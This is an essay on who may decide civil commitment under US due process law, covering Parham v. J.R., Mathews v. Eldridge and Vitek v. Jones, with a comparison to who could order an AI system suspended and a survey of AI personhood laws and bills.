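# Doctors, Panels or Judges: Who May Order a Civil Commitment, and Who Could Order the Suspension of an AI

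## The question and the law behind it

Civil commitment is confinement in a mental hospital that is not imposed as a criminal sentence. The U.S. Constitution limits how a government may do it, and much of the argument is over who must make the decision. The answers look inconsistent. A court must decide whether a state may hold a free adult for a long time, but when parents ask to have their child admitted, a doctor may decide alone, even one who works for the hospital that will hold the child. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for children in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), and in later cases it let panels inside a prison make some related decisions about prisoners.

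A similar choice arises for artificial intelligence. If somebody must have the power to stop a dangerous AI system, the obvious candidates are engineers at the company that built it or specialists at a regulator because, like psychiatrists in a hospital, they know the most about the subject. In commitment cases, American courts have had to decide whether expertise is enough.

### Due process and the right to a hearing

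The Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth, which binds the states, forbid taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, meaning fair procedure. Both apply only to state action, which is conduct that counts as the government's own. A person who invokes them must also have a protected interest at stake, such as a liberty interest, which is a freedom important enough that government must follow fair procedure before taking it away. Nobody in *Parham* disputed that a child, like an adult, has a substantial liberty interest in avoiding unnecessary confinement for treatment, or that Georgia's part in the admission was state action.

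That still leaves open which procedure is fair. Somebody without a stake in the result has to determine whether the patient meets the legal conditions for confinement, and courts call this person or body the neutral factfinder. The familiar version is a judge at an adversary hearing, where each side presents evidence and can challenge the other's witnesses. *The Psychiatric Expert as Due Process Decisionmaker* (Berger, 1984) describes the traditional model as an adversary hearing, held before the final decision, in front of someone who is neutral, independent and passive, meaning that the decision-maker leaves the investigating to the parties.

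The Constitution does not always require the full trial model. Berger points out that the Supreme Court had accepted school, prison and welfare officials as hearing officers before it accepted psychiatrists. Psychiatrists differed from those officials because they brought their own professional method, which looks nothing like a trial.

### The Mathews test

Courts usually decide how much procedure is due by using a balancing test that the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's Social Security disability payments without first holding an evidentiary hearing, and the Court ruled that the Constitution did not require one beforehand. Quoting an earlier parole case, the Court called due process "flexible", so that the protections a person is owed vary with the circumstances, and it named three factors for courts to weigh.

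The first is the private interest, which covers what the person stands to lose, for how long, and whether a later correction can undo the loss. Eldridge stood to lose money, which the government would pay back if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because a recipient might have nothing else to live on in the meantime. Confinement is harder to repair than either loss, because the person cannot get the time back.

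The Court's next factor combines two separate quantities, the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result and the probable value of any extra safeguard. Disability decisions depended largely on doctors' written reports, and the Court doubted that hearing the claimant in person before deciding would improve them much.

The last factor is the government's interest, which includes money, staff time and the programme's function. In *Parham*, the Supreme Court counted Georgia's interest in having its hospitals devote their effort to diagnosis and treatment instead of pre-admission procedure. It also worried that an adversary hearing would deter some parents from seeking help by probing motives and family matters.

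A common shorthand turns the test into an inequality. Let V be the weight of the private interest, p₀ the chance of error under the present procedure, p₁ the chance of error with the added safeguard, and C the safeguard's cost to the public. The safeguard is due when

V × (p₀ − p₁) > C

The Court wrote no such formula, but the formula shows that the test depends on how much a hearing would reduce the error rate, rather than on the error rate itself. A procedure that often produces errors can still be upheld if a hearing would produce about as many. *Parham* relies heavily on this point. The Supreme Court conceded that medical decision-making is fallible, but held that a more formal, judicial-type hearing would not significantly reduce the risk of error. So a patient who wants a judge to decide has to show that judges would do better than doctors, which takes more than evidence that doctors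 do badly.

The shorthand also hides the fact that V and C have no common unit, so a court that weighs a child's liberty against a hospital's budget must make its own value judgement. A hospital can also err in two ways, by confining someone who does not need it or by turning away someone who does, and the Court remarked in *Parham* that the second mistake may seriously injure a child. A single error rate does not distinguish between these mistakes, but Berger observes that people may sensibly prefer a system with more errors overall if it avoids the kind they find worse.

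It is also not obvious what "error" means. Berger argues that there is no abstract standard of accuracy for questions such as whether a particular child should be in a mental hospital. One can judge the answer by medical standards, legal standards, or neither, and p₀ and p₁ will change with that choice.

The inequality's largest omission is the value of being heard. In Berger's account, due process has two aims, accuracy and participation. Participation means that the affected person has some input, has his or her view considered, and receives an explanation. It may improve accuracy, because the person often knows things that the official does not. It is also valuable regardless of the result, because it helps people accept a decision and treats them as having a part in running their own lives. Berger thinks this matters especially in mental health cases, where the decision is about a person's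 control over his or her own life. If a hearing never changed an outcome, p₀ would equal p₁ and the inequality would never require the hearing, but on the participation view the government might still owe it. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made a similar criticism in 1976, the year of *Mathews*. Berger thinks the Supreme Court appears much more concerned with accuracy. If so, the inequality is a reasonable guide to how the Court decides.

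### The expert who testifies and the expert who decides

A psychiatrist can take part in a commitment case as a witness or as the decision-maker, and arguments about expertise often confuse the two roles. A psychiatrist who testifies gives an opinion, which the other side can cross-examine and the judge can disbelieve, and someone else decides the case. A psychiatrist who is the decision-maker rules on whether the person stays.

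In practice, the difference between testifying and deciding can look small. Psychiatric testimony sways judges so strongly that, as Berger reports, some commentators regard the witnesses as the real decision-makers. A court-appointed expert, who belongs to neither side, comes even closer to that role. But Berger maintains that when a psychiatrist formally takes over the decision, the method tends to change too. A judge waits for evidence, whereas a doctor interviews the patient, reads the file, telephones the family and forms an overall impression that is hard to break down afterwards.

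Courts have combined experts and hearings in different ways. In *Parham*, the doctor could use ordinary medical methods with no hearing. In *Doe v. Gallinot*, a California case about people whom the state had confined as "gravely disabled", a federal court allowed a medical doctor to preside, but over a full adversary hearing and with a written statement of evidence and reasons. A New Jersey trial court chose a procedure between these two in *Rennie v. Klein*, which concerned patients who refused psychotropic drugs. It called for an independent psychiatrist to hold an informal hearing, with a lay advocate for the patient. An appeals court rejected that procedure and accepted a series of consultations and a review by the hospital's medical director instead.

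Berger sees problems with psychiatrists as decision-makers, however actively they investigate. If the psychiatrist only listens to the parties, it is unclear why the job needs a psychiatrist, since the expertise consists largely in examining patients. If the psychiatrist investigates independently, the parties' presentations may become a sham. Berger concludes that psychiatrists satisfy the Supreme Court's requirements of neutrality and independence. He would still keep them as witnesses in many cases and leave the decision to a non-specialist judge, because he considers a profession's expertise to be also a kind of bias. He notes that psychiatrists are trained to err on the side of finding illness. The Supreme Court has not made this division of labour a general rule.

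Berger's objection to the usual defence of expert deciders applies directly to AI. Courts tend to say that doctors should make a decision because it is medical. Berger replies that calling the decision "medical" is only another way of saying that doctors should make it. Calling an AI pause a "technical" decision has the same weakness. An engineer can testify to how a model behaved in a test and how likely it is to behave that way again. Whether the danger is great enough to justify stopping the model is a further judgement, and the engineer's training does not obviously settle it.

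### What it means to suspend an AI

A present-day AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. To run it, an operator loads the weights onto computers and feeds in text or other data. Each running copy builds up a state, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished task.

Suspending, or pausing, an AI means stopping it from running or halting its training, while keeping the weights so that it could resume. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) describes a stricter version, a reversible suspension that stores both the weights and the state. An operator who saves only the weights can bring the model back, but not the run that the order interrupted. One order may stop a single running copy of a model or thousands of them.

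Unlike suspension, retraining alters the weights, so the model that runs afterwards responds differently. The developer can undo this only if it has kept the old version. The closest human equivalent is compulsory medication rather than confinement. Deletion destroys the weights, and nobody can undo it once every copy is gone. For this reason, Alexander and Simon distinguish an "off-switch" from a "kill switch". They think a right to continued existence would cause legal problems for permanent deletion but hardly any for suspension.

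Under *Mathews*, the difference affects the private interest, because a mistaken order does less harm if somebody can reverse it. But even a reversible pause causes the developer losses that a restart does not repair, such as lost revenue and lost time against competitors.

### Whether an AI has rights of its own today

As of December 2026, no country or US state appears to give an AI system rights of its own. The closest is a company-law bill in Argentina that would create a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, which could sign contracts and hold assets with no human shareholders. A human would still be responsible for its debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). BusinessDay stresses that the legal person would be the company, not the AI that runs it. In August the bill was still before a Senate committee,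 which had just taken it up again (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026).

Even if it passes, it will not supply the liberty interest that a commitment case needs. Corporate personhood lets an entity own property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. A liberty interest in staying switched on would more naturally come with natural personhood, the status of human beings. Alexander and Simon give the usual criteria for natural personhood as sentience and the capacity for self-governance, and they judge that current language models do not meet them.

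How the law should treat later systems is disputed. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the leading case for AI rights as a way to prevent violent conflict between humans and misaligned AI systems. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, respond that natural or corporate personhood for frontier systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous".

American legislatures have so far acted only to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to the California Law Review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms,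 software and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

Legislators in other states have proposed similar laws. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it does not seem to have become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a schools act as one of the only exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation. An Ohio bill would declare that no AI system is conscious, but *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that AI legislation there generally had poor prospects. A Kentucky legislator announced a similar proposal in September, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

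These statutes are weak evidence that anyone has considered an AI's liberty and rejected it. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) shows that several of the bills share a copied list of non-persons that includes AI, weather and atmospheric gases, and that one sponsor was responding to a ballot measure on the rights of a river. Sponsors in other states wanted to stop companies from shifting blame onto their software. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June. The federal courts, and ultimately the Supreme Court, also decide what "person" means in the Fourteenth Amendment, so a state code cannot settle that question.

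For now, when an American government orders an AI paused, due process protects the developer's interests. A company counts as a person under the due process clauses, and it has property in the model and a business that depends on it. The company can demand notice and a hearing or waive them, and the model has no separate claim if it does waive them. The model also has no right that would prevent the company from stopping it voluntarily. An AI could not claim a right to a neutral factfinder, let alone a judge, unless a legislature or a court first recognized that it has a liberty interest.

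## Parham v. J.R.: when the hospital's own doctor may decide

*Parham v. J.R.* began in October 1975, when two boys, J.L. and J.R., sued after each had spent more than five years in Central State Hospital at Milledgeville, Georgia's oldest and largest mental hospital. J.L. was twelve and J.R. was thirteen. No judge had ruled on whether either boy needed to be there.

J.L. was six when his mother and stepfather took him to the hospital in 1970. His school had expelled him as uncontrollable. A doctor interviewed the boy and his parents, accepted their account that he was extremely aggressive, and diagnosed a "hyperkinetic reaction of childhood". He went home in 1972, but his parents could not manage him and soon took him back, and in 1974 they gave up their parental rights to the county. By then hospital staff thought he belonged in specialized foster care. The U.S. District Court for the Middle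 District of Georgia recounted in *JL v. Parham* (1976) that the state's family services department said it could not pay for such care unless he qualified for certain welfare or social security funds. The department never found him a place, and he died before the Supreme Court decided the case.

The state was J.R.'s legal guardian. A juvenile court had removed him from his parents for severe neglect when he was three months old, and he had lived in seven foster homes by the age of seven. When the seventh family asked the state to take him back, the family services department applied to Central State. The hospital's admission team interviewed him three times and agreed unanimously that he would benefit from its structured environment. But from early 1973 the staff were asking the department to find him a long-term home, and that August they warned that he might become "a permanently institutionalized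 child". He was still in the hospital when he sued.

The boys sued on behalf of every child whom Georgia's hospitals had admitted by the same route. On one day in October 1975 there were 140 such children, who had been in hospital for an average of about 250 days. One had been there for almost six years. A commission requested by the state's mental health director had reported in 1973 that more than half of the hospitalized children would not need a hospital if their communities offered other care. In 1976 the district court held the admission procedure unconstitutional and required notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal. It also ordered Georgia to pay for care elsewhere for the children who could live outside a hospital, and identified 46 of them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in June 1979.

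### How Georgia admitted children

Under Georgia's statute, a hospital's superintendent could admit a child for observation if a parent or guardian signed an application. If the superintendent found "evidence of mental illness" and judged the child suitable for treatment, the hospital could keep the child with no fixed time limit. The parent or guardian could ask for the child's discharge after five days. The superintendent also had to release any child who had recovered, or who had improved enough that hospital care was no longer desirable.

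Most children came through a community clinic, which treated them as outpatients first. If that failed, the clinic referred them to a regional hospital, where a psychiatrist and at least one other professional interviewed the child, usually in private, read the clinic's records and talked to the parents. The state had published no detailed rules, so each hospital's superintendent set its procedure, and the procedures varied considerably.

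| Hospital | Screening | Review after admission | Average stay, 1975 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Central | Clinic referral required; staff turned away 50% of referrals | Daily staff meetings on problem cases; weekly visit by a child psychiatrist | 71 |
| Augusta | Two psychiatrists had to approve | Within 10 days, then weekly; clinic team every 100 days | 92 |
| Southwestern | Clinic and hospital staff evaluated the child jointly | Weekly; monthly by a group that included clinic staff | 100 |
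| Savannah | Staff psychiatrist decided, after a clinic referral except in emergencies | Within three weeks, by a group that included community members such as juvenile court judges; then weekly | 127 |
| Atlanta | Only children who were a threat to themselves or others; staff turned away about 25% of referrals | Weekly; monthly outside review of a random sample | 161 |
| Georgia Mental Health Institute | Clinic had to certify that no local alternative existed | Within 30 days, then periodically | 346 |
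| Central State | Evaluator and psychiatrist; 9 of 29 applicants went to other settings | After about seven days, then about every 60 days | 456 |

The refusals are the best evidence in the case that the doctors were a real check on parents and clinics, though they do not show that the doctors refused the right children. Some of the checks were less separate than they look, since the hospital staff at Savannah also directed the clinics that sent it patients. Nobody explained why children stayed so much longer at Central State, where both boys lived.

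### What the Court required

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the boys that a parent's decision alone carried too much risk of error. A neutral factfinder had to check it, under these conditions:

- The factfinder must inquire carefully into the child's background, using all available sources, including parents, schools and social agencies.
- The factfinder must interview the child.
- The factfinder must have authority to refuse any child who does not meet the medical standards for admission.
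- A doctor on the hospital's staff may do the job, if he or she is free to judge the child's condition and need for treatment independently.
- A similarly independent procedure must review the child's need for confinement periodically.

The decision-maker did not need legal training or have to be a judge or administrative officer. The doctor did not have to hold a hearing, even an informal one, and nobody from outside the hospital had to take part. The Court declined to specify what the medical investigation should involve, reasoning that doctors already had established methods and that diagnosis was "not the business of judges". A state could choose to provide adversary hearings.

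The ruling was limited. The Court upheld Georgia's system in general, on the evidence it had, and left each child free to argue that his or her own admission did not meet the required standard. It noted that a confined child, or a relative or friend, could petition at any time for habeas corpus, in which a court decides whether a detention is lawful. The Court ruled only on admission, leaving the district court to decide whether Georgia's periodic reviews were enough to justify keeping a child, and what procedure a child could demand after asking to leave. It therefore decided very little about the boys' main grievance by 1975, which was that nobody had let them out.

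### Whether the question is medical

Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion relies most on the claim that Georgia's doctors were deciding questions "essentially medical in character", namely whether a child was mentally or emotionally ill and whether the available treatment would help. Burger reasoned that establishing the facts was only a first step, because interpreting them took psychiatric training. A judge would still have to make a psychiatric decision, but without that training. The majority added that commitment hearings often gave little real protection, and cited studies in which hearings lasted only minutes.

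Berger's objection, that the label "medical" assumes the conclusion, applies to the first part of this argument. He points out that courts decide many questions they could not answer without testimony from doctors. In an Oklahoma lawsuit over a dog bite, for example, an appeals court reversed the judgment because the trial had lacked expert medical testimony on the injuries.

Berger chooses the decision-maker by asking whose standard of accuracy should govern. For most adults, the standard is their own wishes, since people ordinarily decide how they want to live. Where those wishes do not govern, the standard could be what the best current science recommends or what a reasonable member of the public would accept. Psychiatrists are well placed to apply the scientific standard, but their training has taught them to take the profession's basic premises for granted, which makes it hard for them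 to apply the public's. Berger prefers a non-specialist judge, who could refuse to follow the experts, much as a criminal jury can refuse to apply a law it thinks unjust. He allows that some questions may be technical enough to leave to the profession alone, but he finds it hard to say which.

The majority's argument can hold without the word "medical". Georgia's legislature had already decided which children the hospitals could take, and the boys did not challenge that standard. Each case still required a diagnosis and a forecast, and a judge would have to rely on psychiatrists' testimony to make them. Berger himself accepts that no profession knows more about these matters than psychiatrists. On this reading, the Court concluded that the decision was "medical" by comparing doctors with judges.

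This reply works well for the diagnosis but less well for deciding who is "suitable for treatment". That phrase is loose enough that Atlanta admitted only children who were a threat to themselves or others, while Central State asked whether hospital was "the more appropriate treatment". Choosing between those standards depends on how ready a state should be to confine children, which psychiatric training does not settle.

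J.R.'s doctors wanted him out of hospital, but he stayed because the state had not found him a home. Linda Tiano (1980), in a law journal note on *Parham*, observes that a doctor who distrusts the parents may be able only to send the child home or keep the child in hospital, whereas a court could order a placement with a relative or a foster family. But a court can place a child with a foster family only if one is available. According to the district court, Georgia had budgeted for seven more specialized foster homes and no one had volunteered, but the state had made little or no effort to find volunteers.

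### Parents, families and clinicians' time

The majority also relied on the role of parents. American law presumes that natural affection leads parents to act in their children's best interests, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the district court had not found a single instance of bad faith by a parent. Children often object to medical treatment, such as a tonsillectomy, and the Court did not think that a child's objection should transfer the decision from the parents to the state. But the Court did not trust the presumption completely, so it required a doctor's decision as well as the parents' signature. Justice Stewart, who concurred only in the judgment, came close to saying that the parents' signature was enough.

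Critics replied that some parents use a hospital to get rid of a child. The majority thought psychiatrists would usually notice, since a plan to abandon a healthy child would show up in interviews, school reports and other records. It gave the example of J.L., whose hospital file documented both his family's conflicts and his own severe disturbance.

Tiano argues that the risk comes less from malice than from strain. Parents may be exhausted, short of money, or busy with other children. She cites a study of a Pennsylvania rule that let children aged 13 to 17 object to their hospitalization. Children from low-income families objected more often, but that result is suggestive at most, and Tiano calls the findings inconclusive. A parent under strain is also harder to detect than a dishonest one, because the strained parent may sincerely believe that the child needs a hospital.

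The next reason was that a hearing could harm the family. Having to testify against their child could worsen tensions at home, weaken the parents' part in the treatment and make the child's return more difficult. This is a strong argument against a hearing before admission, and all nine justices agreed that the Constitution did not require one before every admission by a parent. The argument is much weaker once the child has been in hospital for some weeks, because the dispute is then with the doctors rather than the parents.

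The Court's last reason was that hearings would take up clinicians' time. It cited an estimate that the average staff psychiatrist spent only 47% of working time on direct patient care, and expected mandatory hearings to reduce that share further. The estimate came from a brief in which the American Psychiatric Association and others urged the Court to rule for the children, so the profession did not regard the burden as decisive.

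The burden of hearings would not have been trivial. The district court's figures show 445 voluntary admissions of children in fiscal year 1975, roughly one a week for each of Georgia's eight hospitals. But savings elsewhere might have offset some of the cost. Tiano reports another commentator's argument that mistaken commitments, together with the medical procedures that *Parham* requires, could cost more than hearings would.

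### When the state is the guardian

J.R. had no parents in the case. One state agency asked for his admission and a state hospital granted it. Both belonged to the Department of Human Resources, whose commissioner, James Parham, gave the case its name. Two of the majority's four reasons, respecting parental authority and avoiding a hearing that could divide the family, therefore did not apply to J.R.

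The majority nevertheless approved the same admission procedure for wards. Georgia law required the state to look after a ward's welfare, and the majority presumed that officials did so. Nobody had challenged that presumption, and there was no evidence that the state had tried to admit a ward for reasons unrelated to treatment. If the state requested admission in good faith, the remaining issue was whether the doctor's examination was an adequate check, and the majority had already held that it was. It thought the examination might even be more reliable for wards, because the state keeps extensive written records on them. Three doctors had independently recommended hospital care for J.R. after reading his file and interviewing him. The majority also noted that neither the district court nor the children's lawyers had proposed different treatment for wards.

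This reasoning is coherent if one looks only at the moment of admission, because the safeguard is the doctor, who can examine a child equally well whoever signed the form. But it depends heavily on the presumption of good faith, and there was some evidence against that presumption. The district court had quoted an expert witness as saying that some people still saw mental hospitals as a "dumping ground". The majority replied in a footnote that the witness had not been talking about parents. The witness had meant juvenile court judges and child welfare agencies, so the testimony weakens the Court's case on wards even though the clarification supports its case on parents.

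The majority conceded more about what happens after admission. Parents who visit and ask questions can get a mistake corrected, but a ward may have nobody to do this. The Court acknowledged the risk that such a child would be "lost in the shuffle", and it saw some indication that the shortage of foster homes had prolonged J.R.'s stay. It said the district court could consider whether wards needed a different kind of continuing review. Tiano reports that the American Psychiatric Association's brief had gone further and suggested adversary hearings before any ward's commitment, on the ground that the usual dangers of a hearing are not a compelling objection when an agency makes the request.

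### Justice Brennan's partial dissent

Justice Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall and Stevens, agreed with the majority that Georgia could admit a child at a parent's request without a prior hearing. But he thought the Constitution required a hearing within a reasonable time after admission, and that wards of the state should have one before they were admitted.

He began with adults, who are entitled to an adversary hearing before a neutral tribunal unless they waive it. In his view, children have the same rights and may need more protection, because hospitals keep them longer on average and a mistake can harm them for life. He also thought mistakes were common, because psychiatrists tend to hospitalize when in doubt and see the child at a time of unusual stress. He cited a federal finding that only 36% of the patients under 20 at St. Elizabeths Hospital needed to be in hospital, and the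 Georgia commission's estimate that more than half of the children in that state's hospitals did not.

These figures are not decisive under the *Mathews* test because they do not show that hearings would have prevented the errors. The Georgia estimate also depended on other care being available, so it reflects the shortage of alternatives as well as the quality of diagnosis.

Brennan did not think that parents could waive a child's right to a hearing. He cited studies in which parents' decisions to commit a child often resulted from family upheaval unrelated to the child's mental condition, and he argued that even well-meaning parents cannot judge whether a child needs inpatient care. He proposed that a psychiatrist interview the parent and child and be allowed to admit the child for a limited period. A reasonably prompt hearing would follow, at which someone would speak for the child.

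He argued that the delay removed most of the majority's objections. Treatment could begin at once. The evidence would come mainly from hospital staff, so the child's advocate could argue that the child had improved without calling the parents liars. Parents would then have less reason to avoid seeking help. The hospital already had to decide whether the child met the conditions for a longer stay, and a fair procedure for deciding this would not defeat any legitimate purpose. He even thought a hearing might help treatment, since a child who felt fairly treated might cooperate more. Hearings would still take up staff time.

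Justice Brennan, dissenting in part, found Georgia's periodic reviews inadequate, however often they took place. The staff did not tell children why they were there, and the children had no right to attend, to have a representative, to question witnesses or to offer evidence. He thought the staff's good intentions did not make up for this, because they often relied on other people's reports and the facts could be in dispute. The majority replied that due process is flexible and that he was demanding a traditional hearing whatever the situation. It did not explain how a child in J.R.'s position could have contested the reports in his file.

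Brennan would have required the hearing before admission for wards, except in an emergency. The law defers to parents to protect families from the state, so he thought it made no sense to extend that deference to the state's own social workers. The practical reasons for delaying a hearing also did not apply to wards. A hearing would not deter a social worker from seeking treatment for a child, and a ward was already in state care and would not go without help while waiting. The majority had relied on the social workers' legal duty to act in the child's interest. Brennan replied that, by the same logic, criminal trials would be unnecessary because prosecutors are not supposed to prosecute innocent people.

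Brennan has the better argument on wards, at least where the facts are in dispute, because having a duty to act well does not show that someone has done so. The majority could reply that the doctor checks whether the duty was met, but in J.R.'s case the doctor worked for the same department as the applicant. Brennan did not specify who should preside at the hearings he wanted, but Berger reads him as asking for a judicial proceeding at which psychiatrists would testify.

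Alaska has since moved some way towards Brennan's position under its own law. In 2021 its supreme court held that the state's Office of Children's Services was not a parent or guardian who could use the parental route to voluntary admission, according to the legal publisher Justia. A second case concerned Mira J., a 14-year-old member of the Native Village of Kwinhagak in the office's custody. The office could place her in a psychiatric hospital without using the civil commitment statutes, as Koh (2024) explains in *Native Village of Kwinhagak v. Department of Health & Social Services*, but it did not promptly notify the other parties to her child-welfare case, and 46 days passed before a hearing. The Alaska Supreme Court held that the state constitution required prompt notice and a hearing as soon as reasonably possible, and that 46 days was far too long. The Alaska Legislature's *Excerpts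 from relevant court rulings for HB 36* includes Brennan's call for a reasonably prompt hearing among the passages from that decision. Alaska's rule gives wards roughly what Brennan wanted for children admitted by their parents, which is less than he wanted for wards.

### The Pennsylvania case

On the same day as *Parham*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Secretary of Public Welfare v. Institutionalized Juveniles*, which applied the new rule to Pennsylvania's more detailed procedure. During an earlier lawsuit, Pennsylvania had changed its law to treat mentally ill children aged 14 and over essentially as adults. The twelve new plaintiffs were nine children under 14 in hospitals for the mentally ill and three children with intellectual disabilities, for whom the state had separate rules.

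The federal trial court had ordered that children have a lawyer at every significant stage and 48 hours' notice of any hearing, which they would attend. A tribunal would decide within 72 hours of admission whether there was probable cause to hold the child, and a full hearing with cross-examination would follow within two weeks. The state would have to prove the need for treatment by clear and convincing evidence. One judge dissented, calling these protections "an overdose" of due process.

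The Supreme Court reversed again. For mentally ill children, a treatment team had 72 hours to decide whether inpatient care was necessary, and staff had to re-examine each child at least every 30 days. A child who objected to the treatment plan could get a review by a professional from outside the team. Any responsible person could petition the juvenile court, which would appoint a lawyer for the child and hold a hearing within ten days. For children with intellectual disabilities, a doctor had to make the referral and the institution's director had to examine the child independently. If a child over 13 objected to staying, the hospital had to release the child or make sure involuntary commitment proceedings began.

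Pennsylvania therefore offered a route to a judge that went beyond the conditions in *Parham*, but the majority did not treat that route as essential. It upheld the procedure because a team of professionals examined each child, gathered a full history, had to refuse children who did not need care and reviewed the others every month. The majority learned how hospital staff reached their decisions in practice from a single witness, the director of one state hospital. The case also included private hospitals, and the Court left open whether their admissions counted as state action.

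Brennan dissented in part here too, objecting that Pennsylvania made the child start the process. Staff had to tell some of the children about their right to a hearing and give them a lawyer's telephone number, but many of the children could not read, write, understand the explanation or use a telephone. For them, he wrote, the recital of rights would be "a hollow ritual". He would have required the state to assign each child a representative with a duty to make the first contact, and would not have let a court treat a child's silence as a waiver.

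## Vitek v. Jones and Washington v. Harper: when a panel inside the institution may decide

In May 1974 a Nebraska court convicted Larry Jones of robbery, and he was sentenced to three to nine years in prison. The following January, staff moved him to the prison hospital and two days later put him in solitary confinement, where he set his mattress on fire and burned himself severely. After a private hospital treated his burns, the state moved him to a secure unit at one of its mental hospitals, the Lincoln Regional Center, because a clinician had found that he was mentally ill and that the prison could not treat him properly.

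Under Nebraska law, the state's director of prisons needed only those two findings, made by a physician or psychologist the director had chosen, to order the transfer. Jones received no formal notice and no hearing, and nobody had the job of questioning the clinician's opinion. When the examining psychiatrist asked whether he wanted to go, Jones said yes. But Urbom (1977), writing for a three-judge federal district court in *Miller v. Vitek*, observed that Jones had no independent advice and may not have been competent to choose freely.

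The district court ruled for Jones. In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the ruling five to four, with one change. Jones was back in an ordinary prison by then, and the four dissenters did not address the constitutional question because they thought the dispute was either over or not yet ready to be decided.

### Why a convicted prisoner still had liberty to lose

Nebraska argued that Jones had already lost the freedom he was trying to protect. A criminal sentence ends a person's right to be free from confinement, and in *Meachum v. Fano* (1976) the Supreme Court had held that a state could ordinarily move a prisoner from one prison to another without a hearing. Nebraska saw a mental hospital as another place where a prisoner might have to serve a sentence, at least after a qualified person had certified the illness.

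The narrower of the Court's two answers relied on Nebraska's own rules. By statute and in practice, prisoners went to the hospital only if they were mentally ill and the prison could not treat them, so Jones could expect to stay in prison unless both conditions held. That expectation was a liberty interest. Nebraska argued that the same statute set the procedure, a clinician's finding, and that Jones had received it. The Court disagreed, because once a state makes a right depend on certain facts, federal law determines what counts as a fair way of finding them. Otherwise a state could grant a right and, in the same statute, let an official take it away without consulting anyone.

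More broadly, the Court held that the Constitution protected Jones whatever the statute provided. A conviction allows a state to confine someone, but not to classify that person as mentally ill and impose psychiatric treatment without further procedure. The Lincoln Regional Center was more restrictive than prison. Patients were under constant supervision, spent most of their time on the wards and could not earn money. The Court thought many of these restrictions might not have been enough by themselves. It relied on the stigma of being sent to a mental hospital, combined with compulsory behaviour modification, a programme of treatment intended to change how the patient acts. The prison's own psychiatric unit did not force treatment on anyone.

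The justices had questioned both parts of this reasoning at oral argument (U.S. Supreme Court, *Vitek v. Jones*, transcript, 1979). One asked whether a prisoner with tuberculosis would also need a hearing before going to hospital. A justice also commented that mental illness carried far less stigma in 1979 than in 1900. Jones's lawyer answered that the stigma still mattered in a small Nebraska town, where everyone would know, and was then asked whether a federal right could vary from state to state.

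The Court's opinion does not mention tuberculosis, but its reasoning suggests that a tuberculosis ward is different, because it does not label a patient as mentally ill or try to change his behaviour. The holding depends less on public attitudes because it rests on compulsory treatment as well as stigma, although the Court did not decide whether either harm would be enough alone.

In *Fourteenth Amendment*, a law journal note on the case, Knochel (1980) considers the broader answer more important. In earlier prisoner cases, the Court had looked to state law as the source of prisoners' rights. If the statute had been Jones's only protection, Nebraska could have repealed its two conditions and transferred prisoners at will.

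### What the state had to add to the clinician's finding

The district court applied the *Mathews* test to decide which procedure was due. Jones had less to lose than a free person facing commitment, but more than a prisoner moving between prisons. The court thought the risk of error was relatively high when the only safeguard was one clinician's unchallenged opinion, especially since the prisoner might be too ill to challenge it himself. The state had a strong interest in treating mentally ill prisoners, but little need to hurry, because the prison had secure cells, a hospital and some psychiatric staff. Witnesses were also less of a problem than in a disciplinary case, because most would not be prisoners, which reduced the danger of prisoners testifying against each other and fighting about it later.

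The district court took as its model the procedure that the Supreme Court had required for revoking parole in *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972). It ordered seven protections:

- written notice that the state was considering a transfer;
- a hearing, after enough time to prepare, at which the prisoner learned the evidence, could speak in person and could present documents;
- a chance to call witnesses and to cross-examine the state's witnesses, unless there was good cause to refuse;
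- an independent decision-maker;
- a written statement of the evidence and the reasons for the transfer;
- a lawyer, at the state's expense if the prisoner could not pay;
- effective and timely notice of all these rights.

The Supreme Court approved everything on the list except the lawyer. The fourth item requires an "independent" decision-maker, but the district court had explained that this person did not have to be a judge or come from outside the prison or hospital administration. It barred only the physician or psychologist who had examined or treated the prisoner from voting on the commitment. The Supreme Court accepted an inside decision-maker because this avoided "unnecessary intrusion into either medical or correctional judgments". It neither repeated nor questioned the rule about voting.

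*Vitek* is therefore a compromise. The state must let the prisoner contest the clinician's opinion at an adversary hearing, but a colleague of that clinician may decide who is right. The hearing can still be useful, because the clinician has to present the evidence to someone who has not yet taken a position, and the prisoner can point out that an incident in the file never happened or had an innocent explanation. But a colleague is less likely to correct a mistake that the whole staff shares, such as a habit of treating disruptive prisoners as sick. The Court spent only one sentence on whether the decision-maker could come from inside the institution, and so gave very little argument for allowing it.

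Nebraska did not add the hearing required by *Vitek* to its statute. In the State of Nebraska's *2023 Nebraska Revised Statutes* (2023), the section still lets the director transfer a prisoner on the opinion of a designated physician or psychologist. The hearing appears only in the annotations beneath it, which summarize the *Vitek* decisions.

### How one vote removed the right to a lawyer

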